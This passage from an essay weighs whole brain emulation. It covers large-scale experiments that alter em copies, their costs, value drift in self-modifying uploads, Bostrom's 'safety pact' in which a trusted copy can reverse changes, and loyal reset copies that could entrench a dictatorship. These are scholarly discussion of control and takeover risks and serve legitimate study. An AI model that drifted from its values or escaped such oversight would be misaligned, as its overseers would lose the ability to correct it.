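Hanson's prediction of small tweaks assumes that brains will remain poorly understood after people learn to copy them. The 2016 review *The Age of Em* treats this as one of the book's most uncertain assumptions, and a working emulation would make it harder to defend. Its makers could record every simulated neuron, which nobody can do in a living human brain. They could also change a single connection, run the em again from the same saved state and see exactly what differed.

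Shulman describes much larger experiments, in which a superorganism could teach thousands or millions of copies by different methods and use the best performers as the starting point for the next round. It could also alter the copies' software to imitate drugs, brain surgery or genetic differences. Shulman expects most of these alterations to produce impaired or mentally ill copies, which the experimenters would delete. If ems can suffer, this research would be horrifying.

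The cost of such experiments determines what they would find. At the lawyer's $5 an hour, testing a million altered copies for an hour each would cost $5 million. If one alteration in 10,000 helped, the test could find 100 useful ones. If each raised output by 1 per cent and they didn't interfere with one another, all 100 together would multiply it by

1.01¹⁰⁰ ≈ 2.7

In a tangled brain they probably would interfere. Testing every pair of the 100 would cost only about $25,000, but testing all of the roughly 17 trillion combinations of ten would cost about $87 trillion. Experimenters would need some theory to choose which combinations to try, so Hanson's argument would still have some force.

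Slow effects would also be expensive to detect. Following a million copies through a year of experience would take less than nine hours at 1,000 times human speed but cost $44 billion. A company might therefore adopt changes that raised output within an hour without learning how those changes affected a mind's values over a year. Experiments would be much rarer at first, because the earliest ems might cost tens of thousands of dollars an hour to run.

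Engineers can also change a network without understanding it, so a tangled brain that is hard to redesign may still be fairly easy to tune. Some of the trained fly networks did their task almost as well with motion detectors that worked backwards, and ems tuned for output could change in the same way. The architect's copy might keep producing good drawings while the process behind them became less and less like hers.

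AI research tools would probably speed all this up. If capable AI comes before ems, as now seems likely, it could design the experiments, analyse the recordings and suggest alterations as soon as the first em runs. Engineers routinely retrain language models even though they don't fully understand them despite having complete access to them, and AI could help them do the same to ems.

Capable AI would also weaken the reason for editing ems. Companies that could use cheaper software would gain little from an em that cost 18 per cent less to run, and clients who wanted a particular person would pay for the copy to stay as it was. But Chalmers (2014) suggests in *Mind Uploading* that people may enhance their uploaded minds to match the speed and capacity of nonbiological systems. The architect's copy might then want an upgrade even though its clients wanted it unmodified.

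### Would a copied person make AI safer?

Some people favour emulation because a copied person would keep their human values, so nobody would have to write those values down. John (2016), in *Whole Brain Emulation as a Building Block for AGI*, reports Carl Shulman and Anna Salamon's argument that researchers who care about safety could be among the first uploads and, running faster than other people, might work out how to make AGI safe before anyone built it. John asks whose brain we should trust with this, since everyone's reasoning has flaws, and says that his own bipolar disorder would make him a dangerous choice. The plan also needs emulation to come before AGI, which now looks very unlikely unless other AI development slows down or stops for a long time.

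Critics of emulation research can accept that a faithful copy might well be worth the risk if the alternative were an AI without human values. But an upload could damage its values by accident while trying to make itself more intelligent, or great power could corrupt it. It would also be cut off from other people. At 1,000 times human speed, a human colleague's one-minute reply would feel to the upload like a wait of almost 17 hours.

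The supporters' plan works only if the uploads stay human until they finish their work. If 100 of them worked for a month at that speed, they would do more than 8,000 years of research, but each would have lived for 83 years in very strange conditions. Resetting them after every year of experience, as Shulman's superorganisms might, would limit the drift. But each new copy would have to learn its predecessor's discoveries from notes, and any insight that nobody had managed to write down would be lost.

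Bostrom suggests a "safety pact", in which an upload that modifies itself gives a trusted copy the power to reverse the changes. The architect's copy could improve its memory while an unmodified copy watched for changes she would have rejected beforehand. This seems sensible for small improvements, but after a large one, the unmodified copy might no longer understand the modified copy well enough to judge it.

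Who is uploaded first could matter for a very long time. Shulman points out that loyal copies could staff an entire police force or army, with regular resets to stop them from changing their minds. They could protect a liberal constitution or make a dictatorship permanent. He therefore wants people to select and test early emulations very carefully, before competition starts to shape their values.

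Another objection is that the research could make AI more dangerous even if no upload ever runs. AI companies could use partial results, such as one of the brain's learning rules, to build the loosely brain-based AI that Bostrom and Eth worry about. Using machine learning to fill gaps in a copy carries a similar risk. The copy might behave like a person for half a minute, then gradually become alien because it didn't learn as a person does. Supporters can reply that some research, such as mapping the brain's wiring, reveals much less about how the brain learns.

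The arguments on both sides of this debate depend partly on how tangled the brain's parts are. If Hanson is right, an upload might keep its human structure for a long time, because most large changes would harm it, and a half-finished emulation would give AI companies few parts that work on their own. If the parts are easy to separate, companies could use them sooner, and an upload could replace much of itself before finishing the work it was copied to do. The brain's learning rule is the hardest case for supporters of emulation. If Byrnes is right, engineers could copy the rule without human drives, however tangled an adult brain is, because a short rule can produce a very complicated mind.
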